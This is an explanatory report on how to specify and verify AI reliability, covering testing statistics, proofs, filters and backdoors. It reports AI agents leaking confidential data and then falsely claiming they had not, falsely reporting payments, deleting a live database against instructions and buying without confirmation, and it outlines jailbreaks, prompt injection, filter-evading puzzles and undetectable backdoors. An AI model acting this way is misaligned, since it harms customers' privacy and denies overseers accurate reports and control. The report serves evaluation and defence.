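# Resistance to failure, attack and data breach as a reliability requirement for AI systems

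## What a requirement to resist failure covers

Reliability engineering is the study of how often things fail and how to make failures rarer. Engineers have long applied it to reactors, aircraft and computer programs. They now apply it to AI systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies let these systems answer customers, write code and handle private records. The systems make mistakes, outsiders trick them into making worse ones, and either kind of mistake can expose the data they hold. Anyone who buys, builds or regulates an AI system must therefore decide how much resistance to failure is enough and what would count as proof of it.

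Reliability here means the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, uses a very similar definition from an international standard: the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

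The length of the period matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose a system fails in one conversation out of 1,000, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of no failures is then about 82% over 200 conversations (0.999²⁰⁰) and 37% over 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A shop with 200 conversations a day would more likely than not see a failure within a five-day week, even though the system handles 99.9% of conversations without failing.

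### Failure, operating conditions and evidence

An online shop might want a customer-service agent. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. This one can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds, and the vendor's brochure says it is 99.9% reliable. What has the vendor promised the shop?

So far, the requirement covers very little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions and evidence, which together form a "reliability triangle". The brochure has none of these.

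A refund agent fails if it pays out the wrong amount. It also fails if it makes the right decision about a refund but reveals private information in the process. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, included a case much like this. A customer asking for a refund had an internal risk flag on file, and company policy sent such cases to a supervisor. Nobody attacked the agent. In one run, its written reasoning included the rule against sharing risk flags with the customer. It then sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds, and afterwards reported that it had revealed none of this. Sending the case to a supervisor was the right decision, so a test of decisions alone would have missed the leak.

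Other runs had much the same result. When the Korean institute ran the refund scenario and a similar one about a late delivery, two of the three models met between 83% and 98% of the criteria for doing the job correctly. But at most 20% of those models' runs met every criterion for handling data safely.

A failure is any outcome or action that breaks a requirement on what the system must or must not do, including a data leak. The prohibitions need to be explicit because an agent under pressure to finish a task can use bad means to do so. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment in which six AI assistants pursued a refund after the deadline for claiming it had passed. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the passenger's mother, which it had learned of from a confidential email. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses for the bank's identity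 checks. Each model was run only once, so the experiment gives no rates, but its results are useful for deciding what to forbid.

The definition also has to ensure that the agent still gives right answers. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks grounds for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. This is reasonable, but an agent that passed every case to a person would record no failures and still be useless. The shop therefore has to name the requests that the agent must complete as well as the ones it must refuse.

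Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and threats under which a reliability claim should hold. For the shop they might include customers who write in Polish, the week before Christmas, an order database that sometimes times out, and people who lie about what arrived in the parcel. If a vendor tests the system only with polite English speakers who have genuine complaints, the results don't show whether it is reliable under any of these conditions.

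Evidence that an AI system resists failure comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while conditions stay materially the same. It also depends on who built the test. The Singaporean and Korean institutes ran the same six Singaporean scenarios on the same three models, but each built its own test environment. The best model had no faults in 58% of its runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the test set-up.

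### Accident and attack

Failures reach the shop by two routes, and they need different arithmetic.

An accidental failure happens when nobody is trying to cause one. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket. No such rule existed, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02. A support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a limit of one device per subscription, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The customers in these cases asked ordinary questions. Such questions arrive more or less by chance, so one can measure the share that get bad answers in one month and expect a similar share the next.

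A count of failures is misleading unless it is divided by exposure, the amount of use over which the failures were counted, measured in units such as requests, hours or miles. Pan and colleagues give figures for self-driving test cars in California, where companies must report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58. But Zoox had 0.593 events per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

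An adversarial failure happens because someone looks for an input that breaks the system, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 is not a useful measure of the risk. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets an undeserved refund, an honest customer will almost never stumble on it, but a cheat who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. One such attack is the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to give what its safeguards should refuse. Another is prompt injection, which plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

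The two routes can be hard to tell apart. In Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a British shop owner says a customer talked his shop's chatbot into 25% off, haggled it up to 80%, and then placed an order for more than £8,000. This could be considered an attack or just haggling. The owner could have settled the question beforehand by listing persistent hagglers among the operating conditions.

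A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so its breach rate over time is a poor measure of how well it resists attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead. Effort includes money, hours, skill and experience, as well as time studying a copy of the system elsewhere. It also includes bribing an employee, which takes almost no time and works better the larger the bribe. One could then state the average effort to the next breach, or the probability of withstanding an attack of a given size. They called the idea tentative, and the obvious difficulty was finding a workable unit of effort. Still, resistance to failure can usefully be defined as how rarely a system fails by accident, or how much effort an attacker needs to make it fail.

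The attacker's preparation makes a large difference. On one set of retail tasks in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 12% of the time against an attacker who improvised and 28% against one who followed a prepared plan. Tests also differ in what counts as success. *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, scores an agent on whether it completes a simulated customer's legitimate request. In *FraudBench* (2026), the caller is a fraudster, and the right outcome may be to refuse or to call in a person. A high score on a test like *τ-bench* is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a test like *FraudBench*.

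Researchers disagree about whether reliability includes resistance to attack. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave attacks out and measure only natural variation and incidental faults, whereas Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among those a claim must specify. The narrow scope makes measurement cleaner, but the wide one seems better for writing a requirement, since a refund agent open to the public will meet both honest customers and cheats. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* also takes the wide scope, asking that AI systems function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Resistance to accidental failure and resistance to attack still need separate figures. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that accidental and deliberate breaches can't be combined into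 a single rate without knowing how much effort attackers will make over time, which the shop using the refund agent doesn't know.

### Why a data breach is a failure of the system

For a long time different people looked after these matters. Dependability engineers studied accidents, and security specialists thought mostly about secrets. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out to give them one vocabulary. In their scheme reliability is continuity of correct service, and it sits beside several other properties:

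- **Availability** is readiness for correct service. The refund agent lacks it when it is down, or when a flood of junk requests keeps real customers out.
- **Integrity** is the absence of improper alterations to the system. Someone who edits the refund policy that the agent reads has broken it.
- **Confidentiality** is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, such as the customer's risk flag.

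Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST also describes secure AI systems in these terms. The scheme is useful for requirements because a specification must give an acceptable frequency and severity of failure for each property that matters. The severity of a confidentiality failure depends on the type of information disclosed. A specification therefore needs a limit on leaks as well as on errors such as wrong payments. Without one, an agent that paid every refund correctly but published the customer list would still meet its specification.

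A data breach is a security failure that discloses, alters, loses or destroys data without authority, whether by accident or by attack. The definition includes accidents because a customer whose bank details reach a stranger is harmed whether or not anyone intended it. The law imposes separate duties once a breach has occurred. Unlike an ordinary customer database, an AI system also holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions.

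The same taxonomy explains how accident and attack are connected. A fault causes an error, which is a bad internal state, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the service the user receives. In the refund case, the fault might be a missing filter, the error a risk flag in a draft reply, and the failure the message that went out. A check on outgoing messages could have stopped the draft from being sent. An attack from outside needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the attack do harm, and that fault is typically an innocent programming mistake. A missing filter that leaks a flag by accident is also a fault that a fraudster would look for.

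### What differs from ordinary software

Nearly all of this vocabulary predates modern AI, and most of it carries over. Some things do get harder.

With an ordinary program, an engineer can usually compare its behaviour with a written specification. No specification covers every message a customer might type to a shop's language model. The shop has a few pages of refund policy, and anything they don't cover requires judgement. Baek and colleagues dealt with this by writing between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, as factual as they could make them ("no API keys in any email" rather than "no sensitive information"). A second model then marked each run, and people reviewed a sample.

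The same request can also succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. Rabanser and colleagues object to average success rates because an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same average as one that fails at random a tenth of the time. The shop can use the first agent if it gives those tasks to staff, but it can't do the same with the second because it can't predict which tasks will fail.

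The requirement also covers updates. Vendors replace models, operators rewrite instructions, and someone adds a tool. Pan and colleagues want each change documented and the affected parts retested, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply. By June, a product may have changed so much that a test report from March no longer describes it, even if its name and contract are the same.

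Finally, the requirement covers the actions that agents take. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent's own account of its actions is also poor evidence of what it did. In a flight-booking test by Baek and colleagues, an agent announced that a payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment form, then added the flights to a real calendar. Anyone evaluating an agent therefore needs the record of its tool calls as well as its final message.

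### How to word the requirement

A requirement can take the form of a failure rate, of an attacker to withstand, or of measures to put in place.

US aviation has a target rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Avižienis and colleagues describe a replacement for American air traffic control computers that was originally limited to 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes. They use the case to warn that an unjustifiably strict figure can raise costs enough to make a project fail. Safety standards group such targets into grades called integrity levels, where "integrity" has a different meaning from the one above. For the refund agent, the shop might allow one wrong payment per 10,000 ordinary conversations.

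A requirement to resist deliberate attack can specify the kind of attacker the system must withstand. A shop might require that a lone fraudster with a week to spare and no inside help be unable to get an undeserved refund. RAND's security levels grade the protection of AI models in the same way. Buyers who write requirements like this have to consider who would bother to attack, but a meaningful test needs someone who can play the fraudster convincingly.

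The shop can instead list measures: a cap on payouts, a separate program that checks each refund against the order, and a person who approves anything above £100. Avižienis and colleagues also allow a user to insist on particular techniques. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that the cap exists, but not that it keeps fraud down. Littlewood and colleagues made this complaint about the Orange Book, an American scheme of 1985 for grading computer security. A higher grade reflected more extensive safeguards, which probably helped, but nobody could work out from the grade how often the system would be breached.

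## Why zero failures cannot be guaranteed

The shop could also require that its refund agent never fail, but no vendor could show that it had met that requirement. Testing can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is never zero. A mathematical proof can rule out a failure completely, but only if someone has defined the failure exactly and modelled the part of the world where it would occur. Attackers can then look for failures that the tests and proofs didn't cover. These limits don't rule out high reliability, and some of the theorems that people cite against it prove less than they seem to.

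### The number of clean tests

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that n conversations in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester wants n to be large enough that an agent this bad would probably have failed by then. For a confidence level C, such as 95%, the chance of a clean run has to fall to 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

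n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence the tester needs about 3/p conversations without a failure. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 conversations without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4,603 at 99%.

The required number of tests, n, grows without limit as the failure rate, p, approaches zero, so no finite number of tests can show that the agent never fails. An agent that passes all 2,995 test conversations might still fail once in 2,000. At that rate, a shop with 200 conversations a day would see a failure about every ten days.

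*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that uses the same arithmetic. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the standard's highest integrity level, a system that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, must handle 300,000 demands without failure. A system that runs continuously must run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failure.

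In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined a typical target for life-critical software, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. This target implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testers running one copy of the system should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

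Targets this strict are reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a critical system has one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a target that allows a 10% chance for one of them is not overly cautious.

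Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't guarantee zero failures, because the common faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that a command and control system's total running time rose almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

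They then consider someone who starts with no opinion about the system. If it has run for t hours without failure, this person should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion more hours needs a billion failure-free hours first, or very good reasons for confidence that don't come from the test. Some products do turn out to be that reliable, but it is difficult to know this before they have been in use for a very long time.

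### Whether AI services escape the arithmetic

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing to reach the target. A system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. With fewer inputs per hour, each input can have a higher chance of failure and the system can still meet the same target. Butler and Finelli didn't think this would help much with real-time control, where designers can't slow the inputs down.

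The refund agent fits the exception fairly well because it has only 200 conversations a day and a vendor can run many copies of it against simulated customers. If the shop accepts a 10% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year, or 73,000 conversations, the agent may fail about once in 690,000 conversations. To show that it meets this limit, the vendor needs about 2.1 million simulated conversations without a wrong payment. If each takes 30 seconds and 1,000 run at once, the test takes less than a day.

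Somebody still has to decide whether each of the 2.1 million conversations went well. At two minutes each, that is nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person. Butler and Finelli made the same point about ordinary software, where checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An ordinary program can do most of the checking for wrong payments by comparing each sum with the order and the refund policy. For a misleading promise or a leaked risk flag, the vendor would probably use a second AI model as the judge. False alarms are manageable, since a rate of one in 1,000 leaves about 2,100 transcripts for people to read. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because if the judge overlooks a certain kind of leak every time, 2.1 million transcripts marked clean are no evidence that the agent avoids it.

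Very large services gather evidence faster than any test laboratory. A service that answers a billion requests a day needs only three failure-free days to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion requests. But at that rate it could still fail about once a day, and real users suffer any failures that occur while the company gathers the evidence. The company also has to notice the failures, which is difficult because a customer who believes a wrong answer won't report it.

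The evidence also goes out of date. Daniels and Tudor say that testers must restart the count after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the old data, and that the pattern of use must stay identical. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs correctly for about 35,000 hours, and then fails on 29 February 2020. In another, a million copies that each run for an hour provide a million hours of data but little reason to expect any copy to work for two hours. Similarly, a million ten-message conversations with an AI system are weak evidence of how it will behave at the 200th message of a long one.

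Daniels and Tudor object more fundamentally that software shouldn't be assigned a failure rate at all, because a program that mishandles an input will mishandle it every time, whereas a worn bearing breaks at an unpredictable moment. Standards bodies disagree about this. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns against treating its software levels as failure rates. The objection is weaker for language models, because their output is usually partly random. But much of the chance in whether they fail still comes from what customers ask, so a vendor can't take an agent's failure rate measured with one mix of customers and apply it to a different mix.

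### What a proof can settle

Testing covers only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A common objection is that Rice's theorem, from 1953, makes such proofs impossible for software. The theorem rules out any single procedure that could correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

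Suppose a program that has the property starts only when another program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether the combination has the property could also determine whether the other program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always do that.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. A verifier can also reject every program it fails to prove safe, which excludes some safe programs but admits no unsafe ones. Ammann cites an earlier American project that relied on proofs of this kind, HACMS, in the second version of the programme thesis for *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a British research programme. Components with machine-checked proofs, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter.

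Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory and time, but a trained neural network of fixed size, given an input of fixed size, always stops after the same number of steps. One could in principle settle any question about its behaviour by trying every input, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, which is far too many to try.

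Verification software shortens the work by using the structure of the network. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged (on) and replace a negative number with zero (off). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic. But 300 such units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Good software can rule out most of these in large groups, and it has proved useful properties of small networks. The general problem is NP-complete, however, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

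One alternative is to look for a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. For a network that controls a machine, this could be a quantity that falls at every step, which ensures that the machine never leaves its safe range. Ammann writes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes that AI systems search for certificates and a small trusted program check them.

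Rice's theorem applies again when an agent writes and runs its own code, because the agent's behaviour then depends on programs that nobody has seen yet. The shop can avoid this by not letting the refund agent run code, or by letting it run only code that comes with a proof.

Some impossibility results assume that a system must be perfect. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and trust as the assumption that the system is safe. They define artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability, and prove that the three are incompatible. These definitions don't cover a buyer's requirement that allows one false claim in 10,000.

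### A certificate worked through

Randomised smoothing needs less computation than many other ways of getting a guarantee about a large network. It applies to a classifier, a network that sorts inputs such as images into classes. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and takes the class that the network returns most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

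Let pA be the probability that the network returns the most common class under this noise, and pB the probability for the runner-up. An attacker now changes the image by a total distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. This shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case for the defender, the top class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The runner-up rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The answer can't change until the two meet, which happens at the radius:

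R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker cannot alter the answer with any change to the image smaller than R.

The user has to estimate pA by sampling, so the trial formula applies here too. To be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99, the user needs to run the network on 299 noisy copies of a single image and get the same answer every time. There is a 5% chance that the estimate behind the guarantee for that image is wrong.

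If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 1.16 is large enough to let an attacker change one of them from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of only 0.003 to each value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256. Rotating the picture or changing the camera angle usually makes a bigger change, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate also applies to only one image at a time, and it can hold even when the classifier's answer is wrong.

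Smoothing in this form does not protect the refund agent against a fraudster who makes up a new story. The agent reads text, and a new story differs from an old one by more than a little noise.

The certificate also gives little protection against whoever trained the network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that smoothing works only if the network is right for most inputs close to the one in question. A dishonest trainer can make the network give the same wrong answer for every input close to a chosen one. The network then gives that answer for all the noisy copies, and its average accuracy hardly changes.

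### Flaws that an attacker looks for

An attacker can keep trying inputs until one works. If a flaw affects one input in a million, a script that tries a million inputs at random has a 63% chance of finding it.

Suppose the shop wants an attacker who makes *m* random attempts to have no more than a 1% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.01/*m*. By the trial formula, showing this takes 300 × *m* tests without a failure, which is 300 times as many attempts as the attacker makes. Even this figure assumes that the attacker guesses blindly, whereas real attackers learn from their failures and copy one another. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation.

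NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, published in June 2026, claims that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The claim rests on a theorem in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which adapts Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof, but the theorem is narrower than the announcement suggests.

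Vassilev considers the statement that every program able to print a certain hostile prompt is longer than n characters. If a checker could confirm this for some prompt, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print the prompt. This would contradict the proof that only long programs can print it. So for large n, no checker can confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

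But a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt, which doesn't require working out how short a program could print it. Some finite guardrails have no holes, such as one that blocks every prompt or one that allows only ten fixed requests, so the theorem doesn't show that every set of guardrails can be beaten. Whether the guardrails on a useful chatbot can be beaten has to be measured. NIST's practical advice is sound without the theorem. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage, so that finding another way in takes more resources than attackers have.

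### Why filters can miss an attack

Other results come from cryptography and rest on explicit assumptions. Many companies use a filter to reject harmful prompts before they reach a language model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can do this.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes, and repeats this a set number of times. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

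The attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits to anyone without the time to solve it. The attacker then takes a program that uses random digits to choose the words of innocent prompts, and gives it the puzzle instead. The program produces a prompt that looks innocent. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

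The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to its internals. Both assumptions about the filter are realistic. Ball and colleagues point out that companies keep filters small to save time and money, and that one of the largest, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

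The model in the proof is much less realistic, since it has a special mode for solving puzzles and obeying what it finds in them. The paper argues that an outside filter is supposed to work whatever the model is like inside, so one counterexample is enough to disprove the general claim. This shows that a vendor can't guarantee safety with a small external filter alone, but not how often such a filter would fail on the model the shop buys.

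An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) includes variants that defeat much more powerful filters and need only standard assumptions about encryption. These variants require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

The researchers also prove a result about filters that check the model's answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only to harm that the filter can't determine on its own, such as the distant consequences of a business plan. They accept that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't affect a check in the shop's system that stops any refund larger than the price of the order, but it might affect one that tries to spot every misleading sentence.

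### Backdoors that no inspection finds

A model's supplier can also be its attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to control the model's answers. It can then sell applicants a service that tells them how to slightly change the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

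One way to build the backdoor is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of each application. If there is one, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original.

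An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the signature check, so the researchers also built backdoors that stay hidden under full inspection. For two simple kinds of network, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. No efficient inspection of a finished model can therefore certify that it is robust, because a robust model could have a backdoored version that looks the same.

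These backdoors were limited to networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a further weakness: in one of the two constructions, someone without the key could do at least as well as the key's owner. Their own method works for deep networks under three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers, which training doesn't change.
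- In the remaining layers, small changes to the input can't cause very large changes to the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values of an image.

Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could hide something the model ought to flag. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the backdoor can find such pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output in a reasonable time. Commercial language models aren't built to meet these three conditions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

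A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three sums has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the total is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. They prove that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial, but nobody has shown that refund decisions follow any of these forms.

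The buyer could check the training instead of the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the agreed method correctly. This approach costs considerably more than ordinary training. It suits a supplier that provides only computing power, but it is much harder to apply to one that also designs the training, as most AI companies do.

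### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues accept most of the limits of testing and conclude that AI needs proofs. They argue partly from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that anyone can audit. Nobody needs to understand how the network works internally, provided the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

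Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The proof therefore shifts the uncertainty from the AI system to the model. By their calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, a plan of 10,000 steps keeps a 99% guarantee. With ε at one in 1,000, a plan of 1,000 steps keeps only a 37% guarantee, the same figure as for the shop whose agent fails once in 1,000 conversations.

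*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the main critique, argues that nobody can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. Its best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the rover's onboard software for internal errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. The critique also says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

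A commenter replied that this is an objection to a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which requires a list, not a simulated body. The reply seems fair, but the achievable guarantee is then much smaller, because a machine that can't make any listed pathogen might still make an unlisted one.

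Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Because human behaviour is especially hard to predict, they suggest that the proof should hold for a whole range of possible behaviour instead of relying on one forecast. This works well when the specification is narrow. For example, a proof that the refund agent can't pay out more than £100 without approval can cover every message a customer could send.

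*Safeguarded AI*, the research programme behind these ideas, has since changed direction. Dalrymple led it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed skills.

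Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that it had moved the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would start with cybersecurity instead. The change is partly a retreat from the political aim, but the tools are also arriving sooner than planned. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

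AI is also making proofs easier to produce. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proving software correct has long taken far more effort for larger systems, and Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. The first was that proofs can contain mistakes, and that discovering one tells you nothing about how often the system fails. Machine checking largely solves this problem. The second was that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with this. Unlike a mathematical conjecture, which is already stated exactly, a requirement such as "don't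 reveal private information" has to be turned into an exact statement, and the proof can succeed even if that statement is wrong. Ammann expects people who use proof tools to spend their effort auditing specifications and assumptions, because the remaining errors will be there.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker similarly welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't think they can replace other work on AI safety.

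In practice, the shop can ask for proof of the small, exact parts of the system. A vendor could reasonably prove that the payment program never sends more than £100 without a recorded approval, whatever the language model outputs. The proof would hold against fraudsters as well as honest customers, as long as the hardware works and nobody bypasses the program. It wouldn't show that the approver had read the case. It also wouldn't show that a customer deserved a £40 refund, because nobody has an exact definition of a deserved refund. The shop still has to choose an acceptable failure rate for those decisions.

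## Setting a target for accidental failures and dividing it among safeguards

Industries that build aircraft, cars and chemical plants already have a procedure for choosing an acceptable failure rate. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets it out in guidance on control systems. Engineers list the hazards and what could trigger them, then estimate how likely and how harmful each hazard is. They work out how much rarer each hazard must become to be tolerable, then divide that reduction among the available safeguards so that each has its own target.

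### From a list of hazards to a number

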